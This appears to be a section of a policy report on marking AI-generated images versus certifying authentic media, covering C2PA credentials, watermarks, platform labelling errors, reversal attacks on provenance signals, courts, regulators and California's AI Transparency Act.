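The second risk could grow quickly if platforms visibly marked pictures without credentials. People ignored a missing browser padlock but responded to a full-page warning, and the word "incomplete" lowered trust in accurate news. If a platform marked every picture without a credential "unverified", people would probably distrust genuine pictures from witnesses with old phones long before a missing credential was good evidence that a picture was fake.

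Some witnesses already face this risk, even if the public does not generally notice missing credentials. An official accused of violence can point out that a witness's video has no credential, and most viewers will not know how few genuine videos have one.

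## Edited photographs and attacks that reverse the signal

Many ordinary pictures are part photograph and part AI image. Phones process pictures automatically, and people use AI to tidy up real photographs. Young and colleagues expect most media to end up combining real and synthetic parts. Marking such a file as simply "AI" or "real" can mislead readers, and deceivers can exploit this.

### One photograph in four versions

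Suppose a resident photographs the flooded high street on a phone that signs its pictures. The picture shows a neighbour wading across the road and a litter bin floating in one corner.

The phone merges several frames to keep detail in both the bright sky and the dark water. IPTC's *Digital Source Type*, the vocabulary that C2PA uses, calls this computationalCapture, a value that covers automatic merging with or without AI, as long as the AI is not generative. A credential would therefore record the image as a camera picture made from several frames. The picture should have no AI label, although a platform that labelled every use of AI might add one.

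The resident then crops the picture, and the editing program adds a manifest that records the crop as humanEdits. The picture still needs no AI label, and its credential shows that it came from a camera and that somebody edited it. IPTC retired a separate value for minor human edits in 2024, so the manifest records humanEdits whether the resident trimmed some sky or cut out the dry end of the street.

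Next, the resident erases the bin with an AI tool, which fills the gap with generated water. The program records compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia, which IPTC describes as "Edited using Generative AI". Removing the bin hardly changes what the picture shows about the flood, so it is debatable whether AI has materially altered the picture and whether it needs a label. The credential lists the AI edit after the crop.

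Finally, somebody uses AI to replace the neighbour's face with the mayor's and posts the picture as proof that the mayor joined the rescue. The picture is now a deceptive fake and needs an AI label. But the program records the same value as it did for the bin, and the credential still correctly shows that the file began as a photograph.

The table compares two simple rules for labelling these versions:

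| Version | Value for the latest step | Label every use of AI | Label only pictures that AI created | History in the credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged by the phone | computationalCapture | Yes, if the phone used AI | No | Camera |
| Cropped | humanEdits | Yes, if the phone used AI | No | Camera, crop |
| Bin erased | compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Yes | No | Camera, crop, AI edit |
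| Face swapped | compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Yes | No | Camera, crop, two AI edits |

Neither rule distinguishes the photograph with a bin removed from the one with a faked mayor. The credential does so only if readers can see what each edit changed.

Software can also misread the values. In C2PA's sample record for an existing file enhanced with AI, the enhancement step in the file's history has the value trainedAlgorithmicMedia, which is also the value for a wholly generated image. A platform that searched for the value without checking which step it describes would label a lightly enhanced photograph as AI-generated.

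Some photographs have a credential only because someone edited them with AI. Lynch and Hanna (2025) explain in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that Google Photos adds a credential to any picture edited with AI, but after an ordinary edit it adds one only if the picture already had one. Someone with an older phone could therefore have thousands of photographs without credentials and a few with credentials that start with an AI edit.

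### Meta's labels on real photographs

In May 2024, Meta began labelling pictures "Made with AI" when their files carried a standard signal of AI use. According to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, even minor AI edits triggered the label, which surprised many creators. *Instagram's 'Made with AI' label swapped out for 'AI info'* reports that the former White House photographer Pete Souza found the label on a film photograph of a basketball game from 40 years earlier. Souza suspected that cropping and flattening the image in Adobe's software had triggered it.

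That July, Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which people could click for details. The old labels "weren't always aligned with people's expectations", the company said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*. The new wording is accurate for both retouched and generated photographs, but only because it is vaguer. In the wording experiment described earlier, people who saw an ambiguous label were much less certain how the content had been made than people who saw a clear one.

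Meta now also treats the two cases differently. According to Meta's help page, a post has a visible label if the signals indicate that AI created the content. If they indicate that AI only modified it, readers have to open the Options menu to find out. This suits photographers, because an AI tool can leave a signal even if it only changes a picture's size or colour. But a face swap is also a modification, so the false mayor might appear without a visible label. The person posting it would not have to add one either, because Meta requires people to label realistic video and audio, but not images.

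Meta has therefore reduced false alarms, but in doing so has hidden some serious fakes. Mistakes apparently continue. gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026), a summary of users' complaints, describes "AI Content" labels on photographs edited with the design program Canva's background remover, while some AI-generated pictures had no label. Vít's *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI* describes a similar problem on the social network X, which labelled ordinary photographs from Pixel phones as made with the help of AI.

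Detection tools can make similar mistakes. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the tool after the investigation. The denials do not prove that the images were untouched, and a reader who saw "made or edited" would not know whether the tool had found a complete fabrication or a small retouch.

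Google's Gemini chatbot has also contradicted itself when checking for watermarks. The Intercept (2026) used it to check a doctored photograph of an activist crying, which the White House had posted. Gemini first reported signs of Google's AI, but in a third test it said Google's AI had not made the image. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found contradictory results for a single video and suspected that the chatbot was mixing up results within a chat. If so, the fault is in the chatbot rather than the watermark, but the results would still mislead someone checking a picture.

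### Reversal attacks and the defences against them

The mistakes above were accidental, but in a reversal attack someone misuses provenance signals to make real content appear synthetic or synthetic content appear real. Young and colleagues describe three examples.

An attacker can discredit a genuine photograph by using AI to make a trivial change to it. The photograph's provenance record then correctly lists an AI edit, and a platform that reduces the record to an "AI" label helps the attacker. Platforms can counter this by showing readers the original picture and the edited area, so they can see that AI changed only a patch of sky, for example. A shared store of provenance records could also let people find the photographer's earlier record, but Young and colleagues present this only as a future possibility.

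An attacker can also generate an AI lookalike of a real photograph. A detector correctly identifies the lookalike as synthetic, and the attacker uses that result to claim that the original is fake. Young and colleagues consider a digital signature on the original to be the only trustworthy protection against such claims.

In the opposite attack, someone uses a stolen or misused certificate to give an AI-generated picture a valid signature and a false statement that a camera took it. The defence relies on the trust lists, revocation and security levels described earlier. If the certificate is still on the trust list, even a checking tool that works correctly will accept the fake.

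Ordinary metadata has no signature, so someone can change the date to make an old disaster look current, or a current event look old. A checking tool can prevent this by ignoring unsigned dates, though readers then see no date at all. But from January 2027, California's law requires large platforms to detect and display provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications. Young and colleagues warn that this may lead platforms to show manipulated, unsigned metadata.

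Signed dates also do nothing about a false date in a caption. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* examined a picture that people had shared as showing a march on 16 May 2026, and found that it had been online since at least February. The picture also contained Google's watermark, but the earlier copies were enough to disprove the date.

Visible marks are easier to fake than signed records, because anyone can draw an AI logo or a Content Credentials icon on a picture. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms display their own marks, based on the signed record, and use software to check whether any mark already on the picture matches that record.

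### Sixty combinations of evidence

Young and colleagues also examined what a checking tool can conclude when an attack or an error has damaged some of the evidence. They assumed favourable conditions, in which a company generates and signs the file on secure servers, adds a watermark, computes a fingerprint, and stores a copy of the manifest that the tool can find using either the watermark or the fingerprint.

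The tool first checks the manifest, which may be missing, present with a hash that does not match the file, or present and valid. It then looks for a watermark, with five possible results:

- it leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file
- it leads to a stored manifest whose hash does not match
- it leads to no stored manifest
- a technical error prevents the check
- the tool finds no watermark

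The fingerprint check has five equivalent results. That makes 75 combinations in theory, of which Young and colleagues list 60 as possible. Their ratings come out as follows:

| Manifest attached to the file | Combinations | High confidence | Low confidence | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 22 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| Present, but the hash does not match | 22 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| Present and valid | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
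| Total | 60 | 20 | 28 | 12 |

In 16 of the 20 high-confidence combinations, the file still has its valid manifest. In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or wrong, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file.

High confidence here means only that the file and the signer's statements have not changed since signing. Young and colleagues vouch for the accuracy of those statements only when Microsoft generated and signed the file online.

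The ratings for fingerprints may be too cautious. In eight of the low-confidence combinations, the fingerprint leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. Young and colleagues want a person to review these cases, partly because two different pictures can share a fingerprint. But an exact match with the C2PA hash should be equally strong evidence no matter how the tool found the manifest, at least when the watermark does not point to a different manifest.

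The table counts kinds of result, not files, so it does not mean that a third of pictures can be verified with high confidence. Young and colleagues expect results for most files to be inconclusive until more files carry manifests.

### Why a watermark alone is not enough

A watermark is useful because it survives editing, but this also means it cannot show that a picture is unaltered. Suppose the newspaper puts a watermark in its flood photograph, and somebody later paints in deeper water. The watermark may survive and still lead to the newspaper's manifest. A tool that read only the watermark would then show the newspaper's name beside a picture it never published. Comparing the picture's hash with the one in the manifest would reveal the change.

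Attackers can also copy a watermark from one picture to another, though this is difficult. The copied watermark would link the second picture to the first one's record. Detectors also sometimes report a watermark that is not there.

A missing watermark is also weak evidence. Meta's detector missed more than half of the company's own AI images in the Reuters test of cropped images, according to *Meta’s detection tool fails to identify photos generated by its own Muse* (Sarwar, 2026).

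Requiring the hashes to match makes the result reliable, but the watermark then helps only when a file has lost its manifest and is otherwise unchanged. Screenshots and recompressed copies fail the test, and many pictures people see on social media are such copies.

### Showing where an edit lies

A record of the edited area would help readers tell the missing bin from the false mayor. C2PA lets an editing program store this area as a rectangle, a circle or a polygon. One of its sample records is for a photograph in which AI removed a tree from the background, and it marks the area with a rectangle of 415 by 390 pixels. A viewing program could draw this rectangle over the picture. Another sample, for a video in which AI replaced a speaker's face, gives the time of the edit (seconds 32.5 to 47) and the part of the frame.

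The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. In a 12-megapixel photograph, the rectangle for the tree would cover about 1.3% of the picture, and the mayor's face might cover less. A rule that labelled only large edits would miss many face swaps. Readers need to see what is inside the rectangle and preferably what was there before.

Some evidence suggests that such details help. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, people agreed less with false claims when the record showed that an image was a deceptive composite. But the researchers had pointed the records out to participants, and few people scrolling through a feed would open one. Showing which parts of an image were edited will probably help fact-checkers more often than casual readers.

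C2PA allows a program to leave the edited region out of its record, because some editing tools do not work on clearly defined areas. A program designed to deceive could also mark the wrong area and still sign the record. Showing the original can expose something the editor removed for a good reason, such as a witness's face.

### The cost of each mistake

Suppose a witness films a police officer beating someone, and a platform wrongly labels the video as AI-generated. Some viewers will probably believe the video less, because Altay and Gilardi's participants reacted to wrong labels on headlines about as strongly as to correct ones. The officer can also cite the label as independent support for a denial.

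These errors may affect important evidence more often than other pictures. The head of the detection company ZeroGPT told NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, that blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can cause the company's detector to label real pictures as AI-generated. News photographs from conflict zones often have several of these qualities, so a detector's average error rate could understate how often it mislabels them.

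The fake flood picture could have a false credential stating that a camera took it. The most detailed credential that Trattner and colleagues tested raised the credibility of an outlet's images by about 13% of the scale, while the "AI-generated" label in the German study lowered belief by about 9%. The measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but the two mistakes could change an individual reader's belief by similar amounts.

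For any single picture, a false credential is probably worse than a false AI label. A deceiver chooses which fake to certify, so the error falls on content meant to do harm. An editor who sees a valid credential may also skip the checks that would have exposed the fake. The witness with the mislabelled video can still point to other recordings or supply the original file.

False AI labels could still do more harm in total, because they occur without an attacker and even a detector with a low error rate would produce tens of thousands of them on a large platform.

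Each kind of error mainly damages the system that produced it. False AI labels make people ignore or resent labels, and Meta responded to complaints by making its labels vaguer and hiding some of them. These errors may even strengthen the case for credentials, because a signed original is the best evidence against a wrong label. False credentials damage certification more severely, because credentials are supposed to be proof and because a company responding to a flaw may revoke honest photographers' certificates too, as Nikon did.

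A platform that uses both designs could catch some false credentials by looking for contradictions, such as a manifest that records a camera picture with no AI edits in a file that contains an AI generator's watermark. The procedure Young and colleagues describe would miss this contradiction because it skips the watermark check once the manifest has passed.

The extra check would cause few false alarms. Suppose one of the fakes in the earlier feed, which had 40 genuine credentials and 2 forged ones, still has its watermark. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would catch that fake. Across many such feeds, it would wrongly flag about one genuine credential for every 25 fakes it caught.

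## Which design helps people check AI-generated information

Oversight here means the ability of people and institutions to find, check and correct AI-generated information, and to hold someone accountable for it. They have very different amounts of time and power to do this. A reader looks at a fake flood picture for a few seconds, a fact-checker can spend an afternoon on it, and a court can order someone to hand over the original file.

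| User | Question to answer | Most useful mark |
|---|---|---|
| Reader scrolling a feed | Should I believe or share this post? | A visible AI label, or a credential from a known publisher |
| Platform moderator | Does this post break a rule or need a notice? | The AI generator's manifest or watermark |
| Journalist or fact-checker | Where and when did this picture come from? | Both |
| Court | Is this item what the party says it is? | A camera's credential |
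| Regulator | Whose AI system made this? | The AI generator's manifest or watermark |

### A reader scrolling a feed

An AI label suits readers in a hurry because they can see it without clicking. Someone who notices the label on a fake picture of a flood has much less reason to believe the picture. A credential takes more effort to check because the reader has to open it, recognise the signer and decide whether to trust them.

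Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, is testing how much of that effort it can remove. In 2026 it began adding Content Credentials to photographs on its website, and it plans to extend them to audio and video. Readers open a "cr" mark to see who published a picture and how it has changed. Suspilne has a certificate that identifies it as the publisher, and BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, paid for two cameras that sign their pictures. Two cameras can supply only a small share of its pictures, so most of its credentials can at best show that Suspilne vouched for a photograph.

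According to CEETV's *BBC: Providing Ukrainian audiences with content they can trust* (2026), the BBC was still testing in July whether users understood the data. The Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union (ABU) listed two BBC managers as speakers for a provenance summit in Tokyo that October. In *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, which reports on the summit, the Japanese columnist 小寺 (Kodera, 2026) writes that people once expected signatures to expose fakes, but that the practical problem is now how to sign what is real.

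An earlier fake about the war shows why broadcasters want this. In April 2022 a video blaming Ukraine for a missile attack on a station that killed 57 people circulated with the BBC's logo and watermark. The BBC's Laura Ellis told IBC, a broadcasting trade body, that "the only thing we could do was tweet denials". A fake of this kind can be made with ordinary editing software, so it may contain no AI and need no AI label. A BBC credential would have been much harder to copy than the logo, but viewers would have had to know that the BBC normally attached one and notice that it was missing.

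On 6 October 2026 the British government announced a trial of Content Credentials on some of its digital content over the following weeks. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* directs the public, journalists and fact-checkers to free tools, such as Adobe's Inspect, that show who created an item and whether it came from an official channel. Few people scrolling through a feed will upload a picture to another website to check it, so the trial will probably help journalists more than ordinary readers.

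A partial trial also gives readers little reason to doubt an unsigned picture, because a missing credential is suspicious only when readers know the publisher signs nearly everything.

### A platform moderator

A moderator decides whether to leave a post alone, add a notice, show it to fewer people or remove it. Software can read marks from AI generators as soon as somebody uploads a file, so the moderator can find AI content without waiting for a complaint.

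Most of the harder decisions depend on what a post does, not how somebody made it. An AI label on a sexual deepfake doesn't help the person it depicts, and a fraudulent advertisement is still fraudulent if its pictures are real. Young and colleagues describe an internal Microsoft analysis which found that combining several marking methods might add some benefit, but that provenance records, watermarks and fingerprints were expected to do little to reduce harm for some categories of risk.

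A moderator also can't judge whether an item is misleading by how much of it AI produced. In July 2024, a deepfake showed President Biden cursing beside a false PBS NewsHour label. Leibowicz (2024) points out in *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* that a version with a single AI-generated word could have misled people just as well, if that word was a profanity.

Credentials can help a moderator avoid wrong AI labels. In the earlier feed of 1,000 pictures, a detector with a 5% error rate wrongly labelled 40 of the 800 authentic ones. If the platform exempted pictures with a valid camera credential, and half of the authentic ones had one, wrong labels would fall to about 20. If only 5% had one, they would fall to 38. The exemption would also apply to any fake with a forged credential, so the platform would need the extra watermark check described earlier.

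A missing certification mark is a poor reason to act against a post. As long as few cameras sign their pictures, a moderator who held back every uncertified picture would mostly hold back authentic ones.

If a real photograph of a flood has the wrong town in its caption, neither an AI label nor an authenticity certificate lets a moderator correct it. Leibowicz suggests community-written notes, such as those on X, as one alternative. X publishes a note only if enough raters from different sides of the political spectrum agree on it. A note can give the correct town, but it takes time to write and approve.

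### A journalist or fact-checker

A fact-checker wants to know who took a picture, where and when, and whether anyone has changed it. Both designs provide clues. An AI generator's watermark in the fake flood picture would quickly show that AI was involved. The camera's credential on the real photograph would list a device and perhaps a time, and the fact-checker could compare that time with weather records.

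When a picture has neither an AI label nor a certificate of authenticity, fact-checkers use methods that predate both. They look for earlier copies, compare buildings with known photographs of the street, and ask the person who posted the picture for the original file. *Content provenance and authentication for trusted content with C2PA* (Hoffmann, Arcidiacono and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining provenance records with forensic detection, which looks for signs of manipulation in the content itself, and considers detection especially useful when provenance data is unavailable.

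Fact-checkers can also use evidence too weak to show the public. If a fingerprint matches an older picture, they can compare the two by eye. Young and colleagues argue that journalists and civil society groups are less likely to rely too heavily on such a result, because it is only one part of their investigation.

Checking a credential can also be safer for a journalist's source than using an online detector. Hoffmann and colleagues explain that the official C2PA checking site examines the file on the user's own computer. The journalist can therefore check a confidential picture without sending it to anyone.

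Newsrooms can lose credentials before they publish. Kodera reports that Adobe Premiere supports C2PA but specialised programs for editing broadcast news do not. His tasks for broadcasters include checking what their content management systems keep, requiring C2PA support when they buy equipment, and measuring how many credentials survive the whole workflow. Fact-checkers could also use a broadcaster's measurement to judge how suspicious to be of an unsigned picture from it.

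### A court

Suppose a shopkeeper on the flooded high street sues an insurer and offers the newspaper's photograph as evidence. Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the shopkeeper must produce enough evidence to support a finding that the photograph is what they say it is. A neighbour who was there can testify that it fairly shows the street that afternoon, so a photograph from an old phone can be admitted without a credential.

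A credential could make the shopkeeper's task easier. Since 2017, Rule 902 has let a qualified person certify in writing, instead of appearing in court, that an electronic process produces accurate records or that a copy matches the original file. Lawyers commonly show such a match by comparing hashes, and a camera's signature also depends on a hash, so an expert could probably certify a signed photograph this way. The insurer could still argue that somebody had staged the scene, or cite the security criticisms of C2PA described earlier.

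An AI label is weaker evidence in court because nobody can cross-examine the software that applied it. Proposed Rule 707, which federal rulemakers published for public comment in August 2025, would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. If the insurer relied on a detector's result to show that the flood photograph was AI-generated, the rule would probably require the insurer to show that the detector's method was reliable.

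The rulemakers also drafted a rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), but held it in reserve. Under that draft, the insurer would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding that AI had fabricated the picture. If it did, the shopkeeper would have to show that the picture was more likely than not authentic. As long as few cameras sign their pictures, a missing credential should not be enough to meet the insurer's requirement.

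Courts can also punish people who submit fakes. In September 2025 a California judge dismissed a housing case, Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfake video of a witness. The court could punish them because it knew who had submitted the video, but readers and moderators often do not know who is behind an anonymous post.

### A regulator tracing output to a provider

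A regulator investigating the fake flood picture needs to know which company's system made it and whether that company met its legal duties. The regulator can learn both from a hidden record naming the provider, the system and the date, but neither from a visible notice that reads only "AI". The record normally won't identify the user, so the regulator would have to ask the company for account records.

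Credentials for authentic content help hold people accountable for the content they sign. If the newspaper signed a fake by mistake, its signature would show that it had vouched for the picture. But a credential on the real flood photograph would not help anyone find out who made the fake.

When a fake has no mark, a regulator cannot tell from the file whether the provider failed to add one, somebody removed it, or the picture came from an open-weight model running at home. But the regulator can test the provider by generating its own pictures and checking them for marks. It can then post them to see what platforms do, much as Indicator did in its audits. These tests can reveal a company that breaks the rules, even if nobody finds out who made a particular fake.

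### How California's law connects the marks

California's AI Transparency Act places duties on several of the companies that handle a picture from its creation until a reader sees it. The legislature passed the act in 2024 to regulate AI generators, and in 2025 it passed an amendment, AB 853, that delayed the start and extended the act to platforms and cameras. *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the aim as embedding provenance data both in AI-generated content and in content "captured in real life", so that viewers can authenticate it.

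| Start date | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Providers of AI generators | Add a hidden disclosure, offer a visible label and provide a free public detector |
| 1 January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data, keep it where feasible and show it to users |
| 1 January 2027 | Platforms that host AI generators | Not knowingly offer a generator that leaves out the required disclosures |
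| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras and recorders | Give users the option of adding provenance data |

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* applies the camera duty to devices first produced for sale in California from 2028. Older cameras are exempt, so coverage will rise only as people replace them.

The platform duty addresses a major problem described earlier, the removal of credentials from uploaded files. Platforms will also have to tell users when an item's provenance data reliably indicates that AI generated or substantially altered it, or that a camera captured it. EU law, by contrast, does not require platforms to label AI content that they only distribute.

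The rule for hosting platforms could also apply to some open-weight models. A website that knowingly offers a generator without the required disclosures would break the law, even if someone else built it. But someone who already has a copy could still use it to make unmarked pictures.

The law leaves other gaps. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that the providers' duties cover images, video and audio, so an AI-written article about the flood needs no mark. State authorities can seek civil penalties, but members of the public cannot sue under the act. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, according to Crowell & Moring's *California's AI Transparency Act (CAITA) May Be Amended*. The firm also warned that skilled deceivers could exploit people's reliance on the detectors.

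A free public detector also creates a security problem, because an attacker can alter a picture slightly, submit it, and repeat until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Young and colleagues recommend safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company opens its detector to everyone.

AB 2713, a bill by the same legislator, would revise the platform duties, including the duty to let users inspect provenance data. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) analysed the bill for a hearing in April 2026. According to a summary by CalMatters, a news organisation that tracks state bills, platforms would not have to act on provenance data that does not comply with widely adopted specifications.

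### Label AI output or certify real media

EU regulators start by requiring companies to mark AI output. The best argument for this approach is that authorities can identify and fine the companies responsible. One company can mark billions of images, while certifying photographs requires new cameras and the cooperation of the people who use them. A witness with an old phone also doesn't have to do anything when the duty is to mark AI output. Like the EU rules, South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, requires generative AI products to indicate that their output is AI-generated.

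The approach works best against people who use a mainstream generator and don't remove its marks. Young and colleagues add that readers may trust a visible mark without opening the signed record.

Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, expects platforms to get worse at identifying AI content as it becomes more realistic. In a post quoted in Engadget's *Instagram chief*, he predicts that "it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media". He proposes that camera makers do this by signing images at capture.

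His argument is strong against detectors that look for visual flaws, because better generators leave fewer of them. It is much weaker against watermarks, since a more realistic picture can carry one just as well. Certification would also move much of the work from platforms to camera makers, which would suit Instagram. Indicator's audits showed that Instagram has a poor record on the easier task.

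Mosseri still supports AI labels. TechSpot's *Instagram CEO says in the age of AI, you can't assume what you see online is real* quotes him urging platforms to "Label AI-generated content and verify authentic content". He also wants them to show signals about the credibility of the person posting. He differs from the EU mainly in which kind of mark he expects to last.

News organisations have their own reasons to certify content. Quinn (2025) argues in *C2PA and Media Provenance updates*, a presentation for the press standards body IPTC, that proving what is real is easier than detecting what is fake. That is true for a publisher's own pictures, because the publisher knows where they came from, but it does not help with a stranger's video. At IPTC's provenance summit in Toronto in April 2026, Angela Pacienza of The Globe and Mail urged media organisations to take the lead. They can start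 signing their content without waiting for platforms, but they still need platforms to keep the signatures.

### Mark both, or protect people who cannot sign

Google wants to sort pictures by whether they come with proof of how they were made, not by whether AI made them. This avoids having to decide how much use of AI turns a photograph into an AI image. The proof can cover both the camera capture and any later edits, so readers can judge whether the edits matter.

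Under Google's division, most existing pictures count as lacking proof, for many reasons unrelated to deception. The Google Photos help page lists some of these reasons. The app may find a credential that a bug in another program damaged, or one in a version it doesn't support. It also can't read credentials that another program stored online instead of in the file. A picture's credential can therefore be readable in one app but not in another.

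WITNESS puts first the people whose authentic recordings lack credentials. Its best argument is that mistaken distrust harms some people more than others. A well-equipped newspaper loses little if readers demand credentials, but someone filming abuse on an old phone may have their only proof dismissed. Young and colleagues cite WITNESS's 2025 essay *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide* and accept that recordings of human rights abuses may need other evidence when provenance tools are unavailable.

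Better technology can help some witnesses. Lynch and Hanna explain that the Pixel 10 has a protected internal clock that the user cannot change. It synchronises while the phone is online and can then issue signed timestamps offline, as long as the phone stays switched on. This would help someone photographing the flood after the mobile network failed. It would not help someone who cannot afford the phone, so WITNESS's concern still applies to how platforms treat unsigned pictures.

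A law can combine these positions, as California's does, by requiring AI companies to mark their output and camera makers to offer signing, without requiring anyone to sign. The positions differ more on what a platform should display, especially on items with no mark.

### Four ways to display the evidence

The table applies four display rules to the earlier feed of 200 synthetic and 800 authentic pictures. The platform can identify 60 of the synthetic pictures from their marks, and 40 authentic ones have credentials. For the last rule, suppose that half of the 60 are altered copies that retain only a watermark. These numbers are illustrative.

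| Display rule | AI labels shown | Credentials shown | All other pictures | Chance that one of the others is synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels only | 60 | 0 | 940 blank | 14.9% |
| Credentials only | 0 | 40 | 960 blank | 20.8% |
| Both, with an "origin unknown" notice | 60 | 40 | 900 with the notice | 15.6% |
| High-confidence results only | 30 | 40 | 930 blank | 18.3% |

A platform that can read both AI marks and credentials should show both. If it shows only AI labels, readers get a warning about some fakes but can't confirm that a picture came from a particular newspaper. If it shows only credentials, readers can confirm a picture's source but get no warning about fakes, even those that AI companies have already marked.

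A neutral "origin unknown" notice would show readers that the platform has found no evidence either way, and could stop them from assuming that an unlabelled picture has passed a check. But in this feed it would appear on 900 of the 1,000 pictures, and 760 of those would be authentic. Readers might soon ignore it or take it as an accusation, which is how some participants in the experiment by Feng and colleagues took the word "incomplete".

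Young and colleagues recommend the fourth rule. They advise companies to show the public only high-confidence results, meaning those backed by a valid manifest that matches the file. Weaker signals would go to forensic investigators. If a platform did show them to the public, it would have to distinguish them clearly from high-confidence results. This helps protect readers from the reversal attack, in which someone uses a trivial AI edit to discredit a genuine photograph.

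The rule suits credentials better than AI labels. A credential certifies an exact file, so a changed hash is a serious problem, but a warning that AI helped to make a picture can still be correct after someone crops it. If a reliable detector finds an AI company's watermark in a screenshot of the fake flood picture, hiding the result deprives readers of a useful warning. A platform could instead report exactly what it found, such as "contains a Google AI watermark; later edits unknown", though readers might still treat this as a verdict on the whole picture.

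Young and colleagues would reconsider what to show if credentials became common and people began to distrust media without them. Checking tools might then also show that provenance "cannot be asserted". Until then, a platform could put "origin unknown" in a details panel, where a fact-checker would find it, and leave the picture itself unlabelled. That would avoid putting a warning on nearly every witness's photograph.

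### What researchers have tested on users

Researchers have tested AI labels most thoroughly, including in feeds where only some AI images were labelled. They have also tested credentials on news photographs, as well as icons for damaged records, but not a feed where some pictures have credentials and the rest have no mark. The closest test of marking both AI-generated and authentic content used "TRUE" and "FALSE" stamps on headlines, which rated the headlines' accuracy rather than their origin.

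None of the experiments described here tested an "origin unknown" notice beside AI labels and credentials. Microsoft based its rule on an analysis of attacks and technical errors, and Young and colleagues leave detailed user studies to later work.

Companies have done research that they have not published in full. In March 2024, Partnership on AI and NIST held a workshop at which several people from industry discussed their user studies. According to Leibowicz, some said most of the labels they had tested did more harm than good and made people distrust accurate content. Without the designs and figures, nobody outside those companies can tell whether the problem was the wording, the placement or the labels themselves.

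A useful experiment would randomly assign each person to one of the four display rules and show everyone the same posts. These would include a labelled fake, an unlabelled fake, a signed photograph with a false caption and a genuine photograph that a witness could not sign. Researchers would then measure whether people believed each claim, were willing to share it and opened the record. Large platforms in California must start displaying provenance data on 1 January 2027, but apparently no comparison of this kind has been published.
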